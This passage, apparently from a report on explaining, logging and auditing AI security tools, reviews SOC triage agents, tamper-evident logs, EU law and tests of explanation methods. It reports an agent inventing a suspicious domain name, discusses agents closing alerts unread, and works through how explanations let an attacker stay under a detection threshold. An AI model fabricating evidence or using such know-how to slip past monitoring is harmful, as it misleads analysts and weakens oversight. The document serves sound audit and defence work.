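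Evidence from daily work suggests that whether analysts can check an explanation matters more than its style. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built for a university security operations centre (SOC), which gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report. Analysts used it on only three tickets in its first four weeks, and they didn't want to rely on search results it had copied out as text. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent on about 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets.

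The screenshots worked as evidence because the language model could write only text, so it could invent a search result but not a screenshot of one. In one case the agent invented a suspicious domain name, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from.

In 108 tickets from six analysts, 91 per cent of the final reports reused at least some of the agent's text. Analysts kept its verdict in 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent, so they often accepted the evidence but judged for themselves what it meant. Of the 40 alerts that the agent marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule that detects a type of network tunnel that students at the university often set up for ordinary reasons.

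This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the analysts decided well. They chose which tickets to give the agent, the researchers kept changing the agent during the study, and nobody independently checked the verdicts. The managers also gave access only to experienced analysts, who may be harder to mislead.

### Closing alerts that nobody reads

In all these studies, somebody sees the explanations. Microsoft's agent closes the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves only the malicious ones open for an analyst, but it writes a detailed explanation for every alert. Bono's trial covered only emails, while a preview version extends the agent from reported emails to some cloud and identity alerts, such as password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

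If the agent wrongly closes an alert, even a clear explanation won't help anyone correct the mistake, because no operator reads it. The only human check on these decisions is sampling closed alerts later. If the agent wrongly labels an alert "malicious", an analyst will look at the verdict and may reverse it.

Microsoft argues that this practice saves analysts time. Only about 12 per cent of the reported emails in Bono's collection were malicious, so analysts who review everything spend most of the day on harmless messages. Its marketing material says that one hospital network saves nearly 200 hours a month by letting the agent handle false alarms. Bono adds that human review of these emails would achieve little, because analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict tend to agree with it.

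An agent may also miss fewer attacks than people do. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents that investigate security incidents, one agent missed 14 of 475 real threats, or 3 per cent. *SIR-Bench* gives 10 to 15 per cent as the typical miss rate for second-tier analysts under time pressure, but that figure comes from general operational data, not the same cases. If the agent had closed every alert it judged harmless, it would have closed 248, including the 14 real threats.

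The argument that review achieves little has a problem, judging by Bono's own figures. In the trial's less favourable scenario, the agent recognises 80 of every 100 attacks.

| What happens to emails that the agent calls harmless | Attacks caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads them | 70 |
| Analysts read them and see the agent's verdict | 81 |
| Analysts read them without the verdict | 87 |

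In all three rows, analysts confirm 88 per cent of the 80 attacks that the agent flagged, or about 70. Of the other 20, they catch none, 54 per cent or 83 per cent, depending on the row. The control group, working without the agent, caught 79 per cent of attacks. Bono concludes that the productivity gains came without any loss of protection, because the difference between 70 and 79 per cent wasn't significant after adjusting for experience. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss.

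The last row is an extrapolation, since no group in the trial worked that way. It suggests that if analysts agree too readily with the agent, the organisation could hide the agent's verdict from them instead of the email. Doing this for every email would create many false alarms, because the controls also wrongly called 35 per cent of the harmless ones malicious. Doing it for only a sample would create far fewer.

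Many practitioners would be uneasy about leaving closures entirely to software. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs and use language models. Participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks presented to them, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A majority wanted the models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. These are opinions, not measured miss rates, but a missed attack does have worse consequences than a false alarm, which an analyst can dismiss in minutes.

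Requiring a person to approve every alert closure might not solve the problem either. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then "skip it again and again". An organisation could end up with thousands of approvals and very little checking. It would probably find more mistakes by having analysts carefully review a few hundred closed alerts without seeing the tool's verdict. It could also add human review for alerts where a miss would do the most harm, such as those involving administrators' accounts.

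### What to show at triage and what to keep

Rastogi and colleagues and Rajhans both recommend a layered display, with a short first screen and further detail on request. Ndichu and colleagues similarly report that explanations depend for their value more on fitting into analysts' existing workflow than on separate display tools. The clerk's alert could look like this:

| Question | First screen at 02:20 | Available for investigation |
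|---|---|---|
| What did the software do? | Suspended the session at 02:17 because its score exceeded the limit | Score of 0.77, threshold of 0.70, policy and model versions |
| What was unusual? | 48 calls a minute instead of the usual 6, a new device and a sign-in at 02:14 | All four feature contributions, their scale and the reference input |
| How likely is an attack? | About 3 in 100 for sessions with similar scores | Reliability table and base rates |
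| What speaks against an attack? | The network address has a clean history | Related alerts, past cases and other possible explanations |
| What should the analyst check? | Phone the clerk and look up the laptop in the equipment register | Raw logs, full timeline and any rationale from a language model |

The raw score is in the second layer because people rely heavily on confidence scores, and 0.77 looks like a probability. The feature contributions are also in that layer because triage analysts rarely use them, and Weerts and colleagues found that showing them did not improve accuracy. Threat hunters and auditors can still open them. Each fact on the first screen should link to its source, so that checking the device takes one click instead of a new search.

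The first screen also leaves out any verdict from a language model. *ContextBuddy* (2025) goes further and presents evidence for and against each type of event without recommending one. Another option is to show the verdict only after the analyst enters a provisional decision, which reduces over-reliance. *ContextBuddy* warns that this delay may instead lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. The extra step makes the most sense before actions that are hard to undo, such as wiping a laptop, and is probably too slow for routine triage.

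Rajhans recommends logging which explanations the analyst opened before acting. If the analyst on the clerk's case upheld the suspension without opening the second layer, an auditor shouldn't assume that the feature contributions influenced the decision. A log entry for an opened panel is weaker evidence, because the analyst may not have read the panel.

The organisation should also keep the agent's original text alongside the analyst's final report. In 26 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues studied, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing. The analyst may have had good reasons, such as knowing that students often set up tunnels. But if only the final report survives, an auditor will see a confident verdict and cannot tell that the original text expressed uncertainty.

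## Storing the record: replay, tampering, access and the law

An auditor who opens the clerk's record in spring needs to be able to rerun the decision and to have some assurance that nobody has edited the entry since January. Both depend on what the organisation stored at the time. The organisation also has to decide who may read the record.

### What replay needs

A replay needs more than the trigger entry, because software transforms the raw events before the model receives them. Suppose the clerk's software divides the call rate by the clerk's usual rate. With 48 calls a minute and a usual rate of six, the model received 8.0. A record that contains the 48 but not the usual rate doesn't show the model's input.

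The spring baseline, with its usual rate of 20 calls a minute, already lowers the recalculated score to 0.64. By then the laptop has also joined the list of known devices, which lowers the score further:

| Source of the features | Call rate, compared with usual | New device? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at 02:17 in January | 8.0 times | Yes | 0.77 | Suspend |
| Recalculated with the spring baseline | 2.4 times | Yes | 0.64 | No action |
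| Recalculated with the spring baseline and device list | 2.4 times | No | 0.21 | No action |

The model, the raw events and the threshold are the same in all three rows. An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the software had suspended an ordinary session.

A full replay of the clerk's case therefore needs these items:

| Item | Clerk's session | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
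| Model inputs, after all transformations | 8.0, new device, 02:14, address reputation 88 | The auditor has to reconstruct them and may get them wrong |
| Raw events, or a pointer to them | One sign-in and 144 calls | Nobody can check the transformations |
| Preprocessing version | 3.1 | A later version might average over five minutes, which gives 29 calls a minute instead of 48 |
| Model file | Version 4.2 | The auditor tests a different model |
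| Threshold and policy version | 0.70, policy 7 | The score reproduces but the action can't be checked |
| Baseline and lookup lists | Baseline 212, device list as of 02:14 | The features change, as above |
| Random seeds | 4117, for the reference sessions | The score reproduces but the attribution doesn't |
| Software versions | Machine-learning library, numerical library, operating system | Small rounding differences appear |

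Rounding rarely matters, but if the threshold for suspension is 0.7, a score may fall just below it on one machine (0.699999) and reach it on another (0.700000). The organisation should decide in advance how large a difference between scores still counts as a match.

Storing both the model inputs and the raw events lets an auditor test the model separately from the steps before it. If the model gives 0.77 on the stored inputs but a different score on inputs rebuilt from the raw events and the old baseline, the fault is in the preprocessing.

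Some systems can't be replayed. An organisation that rents a language model over the internet doesn't have a copy of it, so once the provider retires that version, the organisation has only the stored request and answer.

### Copies or fingerprints

Storing a model and a baseline with every decision would take a lot of space. The record can instead store a reference to each file, usually a hash, or digital fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

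Suppose the organisation records 50,000 decisions a day. Each entry takes 2 kilobytes, and the model file takes 20 megabytes. The software keeps a 50-kilobyte baseline for each of 10,000 accounts and updates it daily.

| Design | Storage per day | Storage over six months | Replay possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model and baseline into every record | 1 terabyte | 183 terabytes | Yes |
| Store each version once and refer to it by hash | 600 megabytes | 110 gigabytes | Yes, while the stored versions exist |
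| Store only the hashes | 100 megabytes | 18 gigabytes | Only if somebody else kept the files |

The second design is the sensible default. It needs less than a thousandth of the space of the first. The third would save another 92 gigabytes, but these cost very little to store. A hash can confirm that a file from an old backup is baseline 212, but nobody can rebuild the baseline from the hash.

Under the second design, however, if someone deletes the file for model version 4.2, none of that version's decisions can be replayed. The organisation should keep a second copy elsewhere and make sure that no file expires before the records that refer to it. For the few decisions that are hard to undo, it can bundle everything together, since five laptop wipes a month would add only about 100 megabytes.

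### How a log can reveal tampering

An intruder with administrator rights or an employee who wrongly upheld a suspension may want to delete the evidence. Access controls make deletion harder, and tamper-evident logging, which usually combines three techniques, makes it detectable.

A hash chain links each entry to the one before. The software calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If somebody changes the clerk's score from 0.77 to 0.67, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. However, anyone who controls the whole log can change the entry and recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer seconds. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a shorter chain that looks valid.

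A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that an auditor can check one entry without reading the rest. If the entries for the clerk's four scores were the whole log, the software would hash each one and then combine the hashes in pairs:

left = H(H(02:14 entry) ‖ H(02:15 entry))

right = H(H(02:17 entry) ‖ H(02:31 entry))

root = H(left ‖ right)

To check the 02:17 entry, the auditor recalculates the root from that entry, the hash of the 02:31 entry, and "left". In a log of 50,000 entries, the auditor needs the entry being checked and 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. The auditor never sees the other 49,999 entries, which is useful when they are about other employees.

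Signed checkpoints make it possible to detect an insider who alters the log and recalculates all its hashes. At regular intervals, the organisation signs the current root, the number of entries and the time, and sends them to someone outside its control, such as the audit firm or a timestamping service. If anyone later changes an entry covered by a checkpoint, the log will no longer match the root that the outsider holds. Someone who steals the signing key can sign false checkpoints from then on, but can't alter the copies already held outside the organisation.

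If the organisation sends a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, an insider has 43 minutes to rewrite the 02:17 entry before the 03:00 checkpoint covers it. Sending one every minute cuts that window to a minute at most and adds little data, since a checkpoint takes up a few hundred bytes.

A matching proof shows that the entry hasn't changed since the checkpoint, but not that it was true when the software wrote it. If the software wrongly recorded an old laptop as new, the log will preserve the mistake. The log also can't reveal an event that was never entered, so the auditor should compare it with independent counts. If the identity service recorded 50,000 sign-ins and the decision log covers 49,996, four are missing from the log.

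Corrections belong in new entries. An analyst who finds that the laptop was an old one after all should add that finding with its own timestamp.

An organisation can't keep personal data forever, so it needs a way to delete entries without breaking the proofs that the rest of the record is intact. It can mostly do this by storing the entries separately and putting only their hashes in the tree. When an entry expires, the organisation deletes it, and the proofs for other entries still work. Simple hashes of predictable data are unsafe, however. If a hash covers only one of 10,000 possible staff numbers, anyone who has the hash can hash all 10,000 and find the match. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the organisation deletes that value along with the entry.

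### What explanations give away

An explanation can show an attacker how to avoid detection. Suppose the clerk's model were a simple weighted sum in log-odds, and an attacker had seen the explanations for the clerk's session and one other. The clerk's session made 48 calls a minute, and its call rate contributed +2.1. The other made 20, and its call rate contributed +0.7. The attacker can divide the difference of 1.4 by 28 calls to get 0.05 per call. The clerk's total was 1.2 and the threshold is about 0.85, so the attacker can work out that the same session at 40 calls a minute would have totalled 0.8, a probability of 0.69, and continued.

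Researchers have shown that explanations can help outsiders copy a model with far fewer queries than they would need using its scores alone, and that some explanations can reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The amount of information leaked varies considerably with the explanation method and the model.

Records also expose employees to each other. The clerk's entry shows that somebody used the account at 02:14, from which address and on which laptop. The reference input for the attribution consists of 500 sessions from the clerk's colleagues in finance, which nobody needs to see in order to decide whether to phone the clerk. Guidance on the AI Act from the appliedAI Institute recommends defining who can access logs and under what conditions. For the clerk's case, three separate views would make sense:

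| Reader | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The alert, the contributions, related alerts for this account | The model file, colleagues' reference sessions |
| Auditor | The whole record, and the model, baseline and reference sessions in a controlled environment | Names, where a code is enough |
| Clerk | What the software did and when, the main reasons in plain words, who reviewed it, how to object | The threshold, exact cut-offs, other people's data |

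The auditor needs access to the model to check explanations, but the organisation can avoid handing over copies by running the replay on its own machines. It should also log every time someone, including the auditor, opens a record.

The person looking at a suspended session may be an intruder rather than the clerk, so the screen should show only that the session has ended and whom to contact. The clerk can see the explanation after proving their identity in some other way.

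### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law on AI logging, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and most security software probably isn't high-risk. According to *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify as high-risk under Annex I of the Act if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure or the management of workers.

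For critical infrastructure, a system must be a safety component to count as high-risk. The Act's introduction excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). Under the draft guidelines, as summarised in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid's networks is not high-risk, but software that looks for anomalies to monitor grid stability is, even though the two might use very similar models. The operator must also have been officially designated as a critical entity, so the same software can be high-risk at one company and not at another.

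The exclusion may be less certain than it looks, because those drafts date from May 2026 and the law changed in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and added a rule that systems qualify if their malfunction would endanger health and safety. A tool that can cut off a control computer in a power station might qualify, even if its only purpose is to stop intruders. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

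Annex III also covers systems for monitoring and evaluating people at work, which could include tools that score staff behaviour. The clerk's software arguably falls outside this category because its purpose is to detect intruders. That argument would be harder to make for a product that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data, or if managers used the clerk's score in a disciplinary hearing. The Act exempts some lower-risk uses, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that systems that profile people can't rely on the exemption, and gives monitoring tools with behavioural scoring as an example.

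If a system is high-risk, three articles deal with its logs:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purposes as identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the wording, which also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose".
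- Article 26 makes deployers, the organisations that use the system, keep the logs they control for the same minimum period. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must also inform workers before using such a system at work.

None of the three provisions requires an explanation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For other systems, it doesn't mention scores, thresholds or feature contributions. The two retention rules cover logs but not the models and baselines that the logs refer to, so an organisation could keep every log for six months and still be unable to replay any decision.

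Opinions differ on how much Article 12 requires in practice. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the clerk's case, such a log would show the score and the suspension, but not whether the analyst had the authority to reverse it. This is a good reason to record more, although Article 12 is worded generally enough that a regulator might accept less.

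The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company that buys such a tool in 2026 might therefore never have to keep these logs under the Act.

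The Omnibus already lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers only the systems the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A security company that builds a triage agent on its own language model could receive such an order.

### The right to an explanation

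Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers to give a person, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The requirement applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system under Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems or cases where other EU law already gives the same right.

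artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, and the Omnibus left that date alone. But the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which is the article that makes Annex III systems high-risk in the first place. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can make use of Article 86 before December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, currently matters more. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. Article 15 gives people subject to these decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should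 check the current wording.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what Article 15 of the GDPR requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have led to a different result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

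Telling the clerk that the call rate added 2.1 to the log-odds would probably fail this test. But an intruder would also want to know what would have changed the result, so the organisation can choose its example carefully. "The same activity on your usual laptop would not have led to a suspension" informs the clerk and is hard for an intruder to exploit, whereas "40 calls a minute would have been fine" tells an intruder how to avoid suspension. The organisation should rerun the model to confirm that the statement is true before sending it.

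The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever trade secrets are involved. The case was about a credit agency, so it doesn't settle how far an organisation may protect its detection rules, but a blanket refusal looks risky.

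The software acted before anyone reviewed the case, so the decision was automated, and whether the clerk has this right depends on the lockout's effects. A lockout that an analyst lifts within ten minutes probably doesn't affect the clerk significantly, but one that costs the clerk a day's pay might. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a log entry for every decision, but without one an organisation would struggle to explain which principles it actually applied in January.

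### Standards and an overview

In the United States, the main catalogue of security controls is SP 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. Its audit controls require records to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An entry with "session suspended, 02:17, finance application, risk engine, succeeded, clerk's account" would meet these requirements without including a score or a reason.

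NIST's controls require organisations to protect audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Optional enhancements include storing the records on a separate system, using cryptography to protect their integrity, and requiring two people to approve certain actions. Each organisation sets its own retention period.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. It circulated as a draft in 2025, so anyone planning to rely on it should check whether ISO has published the final version. Following it isn't legally required, and would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU adopted it as a European standard and cited it in its Official Journal. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay in preparing such standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

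| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Log required? | Explanation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies, practical effect doubtful | No | Yes, on request |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Applies | Not expressly | Yes, on request, for significant automated decisions |
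| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Not expressly | Not expressly, but the person can contest the decision |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Applies to US federal agencies | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft circulated in 2025 | Only for organisations that adopt it | No legal duty |

No rule in the table clearly requires the organisation to store feature contributions for the clerk's session, so the choice is largely its own.

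### What developers log

Developers seem to log very little of this when the choice is theirs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 software projects on GitHub that used libraries for explanation, fairness, privacy or security. The researchers collected 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and classified a sample of 340 by hand.

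| What the statement logs | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the 340 sampled statements was classified as logging SHAP values, fairness metrics or privacy metrics, so the true share is probably below about 1 per cent. Yet 47 of the 85 projects used libraries for transparency and explanation, such as SHAP. Many developers evidently calculate explanations and look at them without logging them.

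The developers' comments suggest several reasons. One blamed a lack of commitment from the top of the organisation. Another wanted to capture only system events and data flows, to fix performance problems and check for leaks. Foalem and colleagues emailed 2,735 contributors and got 22 replies, so these comments are anecdotal.

The study also provides little direct evidence about security operations, because open-source projects on GitHub often log a model's training, while a SOC needs a log of each decision the finished model makes. Commercial security products do record scores and sometimes explanations, as the formats from Elastic and Microsoft show. But the study covered projects whose developers had already looked for explanation or fairness tools, so ordinary projects may well log even less. An organisation that builds its own detector shouldn't expect its log to include the contributions,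 the seed or the baseline version unless somebody specifically asked for them.

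## How an auditor tests the record

The clerk's record alone can't show an auditor whether the software usually decides correctly or whether its explanations are accurate. For that, the auditor needs a sample of decisions and a procedure with seven steps:

1. Draw a sample that includes decisions not to act.
2. Replay each decision and compare the score and action with the record.
3. Recompute the explanation with the recorded method, reference input and seed.
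4. Test the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model actually used.
5. Test its stability, meaning how little it changes when the auditor recomputes it or alters the input slightly.
6. Compare it with explanations from other methods.
7. Compare the decision with the confirmed outcome.

A decision can pass the first six steps and still be wrong. For example, if the model has learned to treat every new laptop as a threat, a faithful and stable explanation will accurately show that mistaken rule.

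### How many decisions to sample

The auditor should choose the sample, and only after the organisation has sealed the log, so that nobody can alter the chosen records.

Suppose investigators re-examine 300 closed alerts that the auditor picked at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0099, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of closures are wrong. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

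Software with an error rate below 1 per cent can still miss every attack, because real attacks can be much rarer than that. At the site where only 0.01 per cent of alerts came from true attacks, software that closed every alert unread would be wrong 0.01 per cent of the time and would pass this test 97 times in 100. Getting the limit down to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 alerts, or 5,000 hours of work at ten minutes each, and even then the software could be missing nearly all the attacks.

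The reviewers also make mistakes. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts working without the AI agent missed 17 per cent of the planted attacks. If the auditor's investigators miss the same share, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.2 per cent.

It is therefore better to combine several samples:

| Sample | What the result can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 closed alerts chosen at random | With no errors, fewer than about 1 per cent of closures are wrong | Rare attacks |
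| 300 sessions that scored 0.50 to 0.70 and continued | Missed attacks just below the threshold | Intruders with low scores |
| 60 attacks staged by the organisation | If the software catches them all, it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of attacks like these | Attacks unlike the staged ones |

In the organisation's earlier investigation, 9 of the 700 sessions in that score range turned out to be malicious. At that rate, a sample of 300 has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one missed attack. The auditor shouldn't pool the three samples into one error rate, because the second and third were chosen to contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic.

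### Replay and recomputation

If the organisation stored the inputs, model and baseline, replaying a decision is mostly mechanical. If the replay gives a different score from the recorded one, that suggests some part of the stored state is wrong or missing. If the score matches but the action doesn't, the auditor should look for a manual override or a different threshold. The auditor should check a session that scored 0.55 and continued in the same way as one that the software suspended.

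The auditor then recomputes the attribution. For the clerk's session, interventional TreeSHAP with the recorded reference sessions should again give +2.1, +1.9, +1.4 and −0.2. If the values differ, the explainer may have changed, or somebody may have edited the record. A match shows only that the organisation ran the method it recorded, so the auditor still has to check whether the method describes the model well.

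### Removing the top-ranked features

In the most common faithfulness test, the auditor removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If the model relied on them, the score should fall sharply.

Suppose the clerk's model adds up its contributions in log-odds, and the auditor replaces one feature at a time with a value that contributes nothing. The score falls from 0.77 to 0.29 without the call rate, to 0.33 without the new device and to 0.45 without the hour. It rises to 0.80 without the address reputation. These effects are in the same order as the contributions, as they should be in an additive model. In a model whose features interact, the two orders can differ without any error.

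Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, set out six criteria that later studies have built on:

- Descriptive accuracy: the score falls quickly when the top features are removed.
- Sparsity: only a few features receive much relevance, so an analyst can examine them all.
- Completeness: the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input.
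- Stability: repeated runs give the same top features.
- Efficiency: explanations arrive without delaying the analyst.
- Robustness: an attacker can't disconnect the explanation from the decision.

The researchers applied six explanation methods to four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that detects vulnerable source code. Besides familiar methods, they tested LRP, which passes a network's output back through its layers, and LEMNA, which fits a mixture of linear formulas and was designed for security. The table gives averages over the four networks. The removal score summarises how much of the original prediction remains as features are removed, so lower is better.

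| Method | Removal score | Overlap of top features between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Simple gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 |

The SHAP results are for KernelSHAP and don't apply to TreeSHAP.

The completeness results matter most for decisions not to act. LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP learn from altered copies of an input, and they need some of those copies to fall in a different class from the original. For one Android detector, only 31 per cent of harmless apps had at least 5 per cent of their copies classified as malware. Explanations for the rest were often empty or meaningless. An auditor of closed alerts could face the same problem, since removing features from a harmless event seldom makes it look like an attack.

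*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used a different test on alerts from a university SOC in Estonia. The test replaced random groups of features and measured the correlation between each group's total attribution and the change in the model's output. Across 2,000 alerts, DeepLIFT had an average correlation of 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and Integrated Gradients 0.18. Integrated Gradients therefore ranked last here but first in the other study. The studies used different tests and models, so an auditor can't rely on published rankings and has to test the model under audit.

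The auditor also needs to compare the results of a removal test with the results of removing random features. Removal tests can make a good explanation look bad when either of two features is enough to trigger the alarm, because the alarm still goes off after one is removed.

An auditor can also compare a model's explanations with those of the same kind of model trained on random labels, which has nothing real to learn. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier that diagnosed breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. If the same is true of a security model, its explanations give little evidence of what it has learned.

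### Repeated runs and small changes

The simplest way for an auditor to test stability is to compute the same explanation several times and compare the top features. For LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP, Warnecke and colleagues found an average overlap of less than 0.5 on every network, so more than half of the top features typically differed between runs. On the Android detector with the longest inputs, the overlap was 0.04 or less, so an operator who opened the same alert twice might see two lists with almost no features in common.

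A fixed seed removes these differences from the record without making the explanation more reliable, so the auditor should recompute the explanation with several other seeds. Methods with no random step, such as Integrated Gradients, always get a perfect score, so repeated runs don't measure their quality.

The other stability test changes the input slightly. Kalakoti and colleagues looked for nearby inputs with the same predicted label and recorded the largest change in the explanation, which was 0.0008 for DeepLIFT, 0.02 for SHAP, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.36 for LIME. These numbers depend partly on the size of the attributions, because a method that gives smaller values throughout will also show smaller changes. An auditor should put the attributions on a common scale before comparing methods.

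A method that always returned the same list would pass both tests perfectly, but an explanation should sometimes change. If the clerk's score would drop from 0.77 at 48 calls a minute to 0.61 at 47, an explanation that stayed the same would hide that sharp change. The auditor should therefore compare inputs that have similar scores as well as the same label. Some features cannot change by a small amount. For example, a device is either new or known.

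### Inputs that could not occur on a real network

Most of these tests, and many explanation methods, run the model on altered inputs. Careless changes to network data can produce an impossible connection, such as one whose smallest packet is larger than its largest, and the model's response to it may be meaningless.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when explanation methods have to follow the rules of network data. For example, durations can't be negative, and only connections that use TCP, a common internet protocol, can have TCP flags. A recorded range must also equal the maximum minus the minimum.

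The protocol-aware version of LIME first draws a protocol from the training data. It then takes categorical values from records with that protocol, varies the numerical values, and repairs anything that breaks the rules. Protocol-aware KernelSHAP also repairs its altered inputs. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT mainly replace the reference input with a real training record close to the decision threshold.

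Two models might give identical outputs on every valid connection and differ only on impossible ones. An explainer that queries them on impossible connections could explain the two models differently, even though their outputs would always match on real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explainer confined to valid connections gives both models the same explanation, provided the models also match on anything else it uses, such as gradients.

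The researchers compared standard and protocol-aware LIME on four public intrusion datasets with three kinds of model (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost), making 12 comparisons. In the table, repeatability is the overlap of the top features between runs, averaged over the three models. Agreement is the average rank correlation between pairs of configurations, where a configuration is one model combined with one explanation method.

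| Dataset | Repeatability, standard LIME | Repeatability, protocol-aware LIME | LIME faithfulness changed sign | Agreement across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1 of 3 | 0.26 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 1 of 3 | 0.26 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1 of 3 | 0.31 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 2 of 3 | 0.26 |

On the last two datasets, standard LIME looked perfectly repeatable in all six cases. With the protocol-aware version, repeatability in those cases ranged from 0.39 to 0.86 and averaged 0.575. An auditor who ran only the standard test would have passed explanations whose top features depend heavily on how LIME chooses its altered inputs.

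The protocol-aware version is less repeatable than standard LIME on some datasets but more repeatable on the first two, where it raised the average from 0.31 to 0.58. Its results are similar on all four datasets, while standard LIME's are either perfect or poor. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't establish why the two differ in this way.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked features with average values and correlated the size of each attribution with the fall in the score. The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. In four of the five it went from positive to negative, so replacing features with larger attributions now tended to lower the score less.

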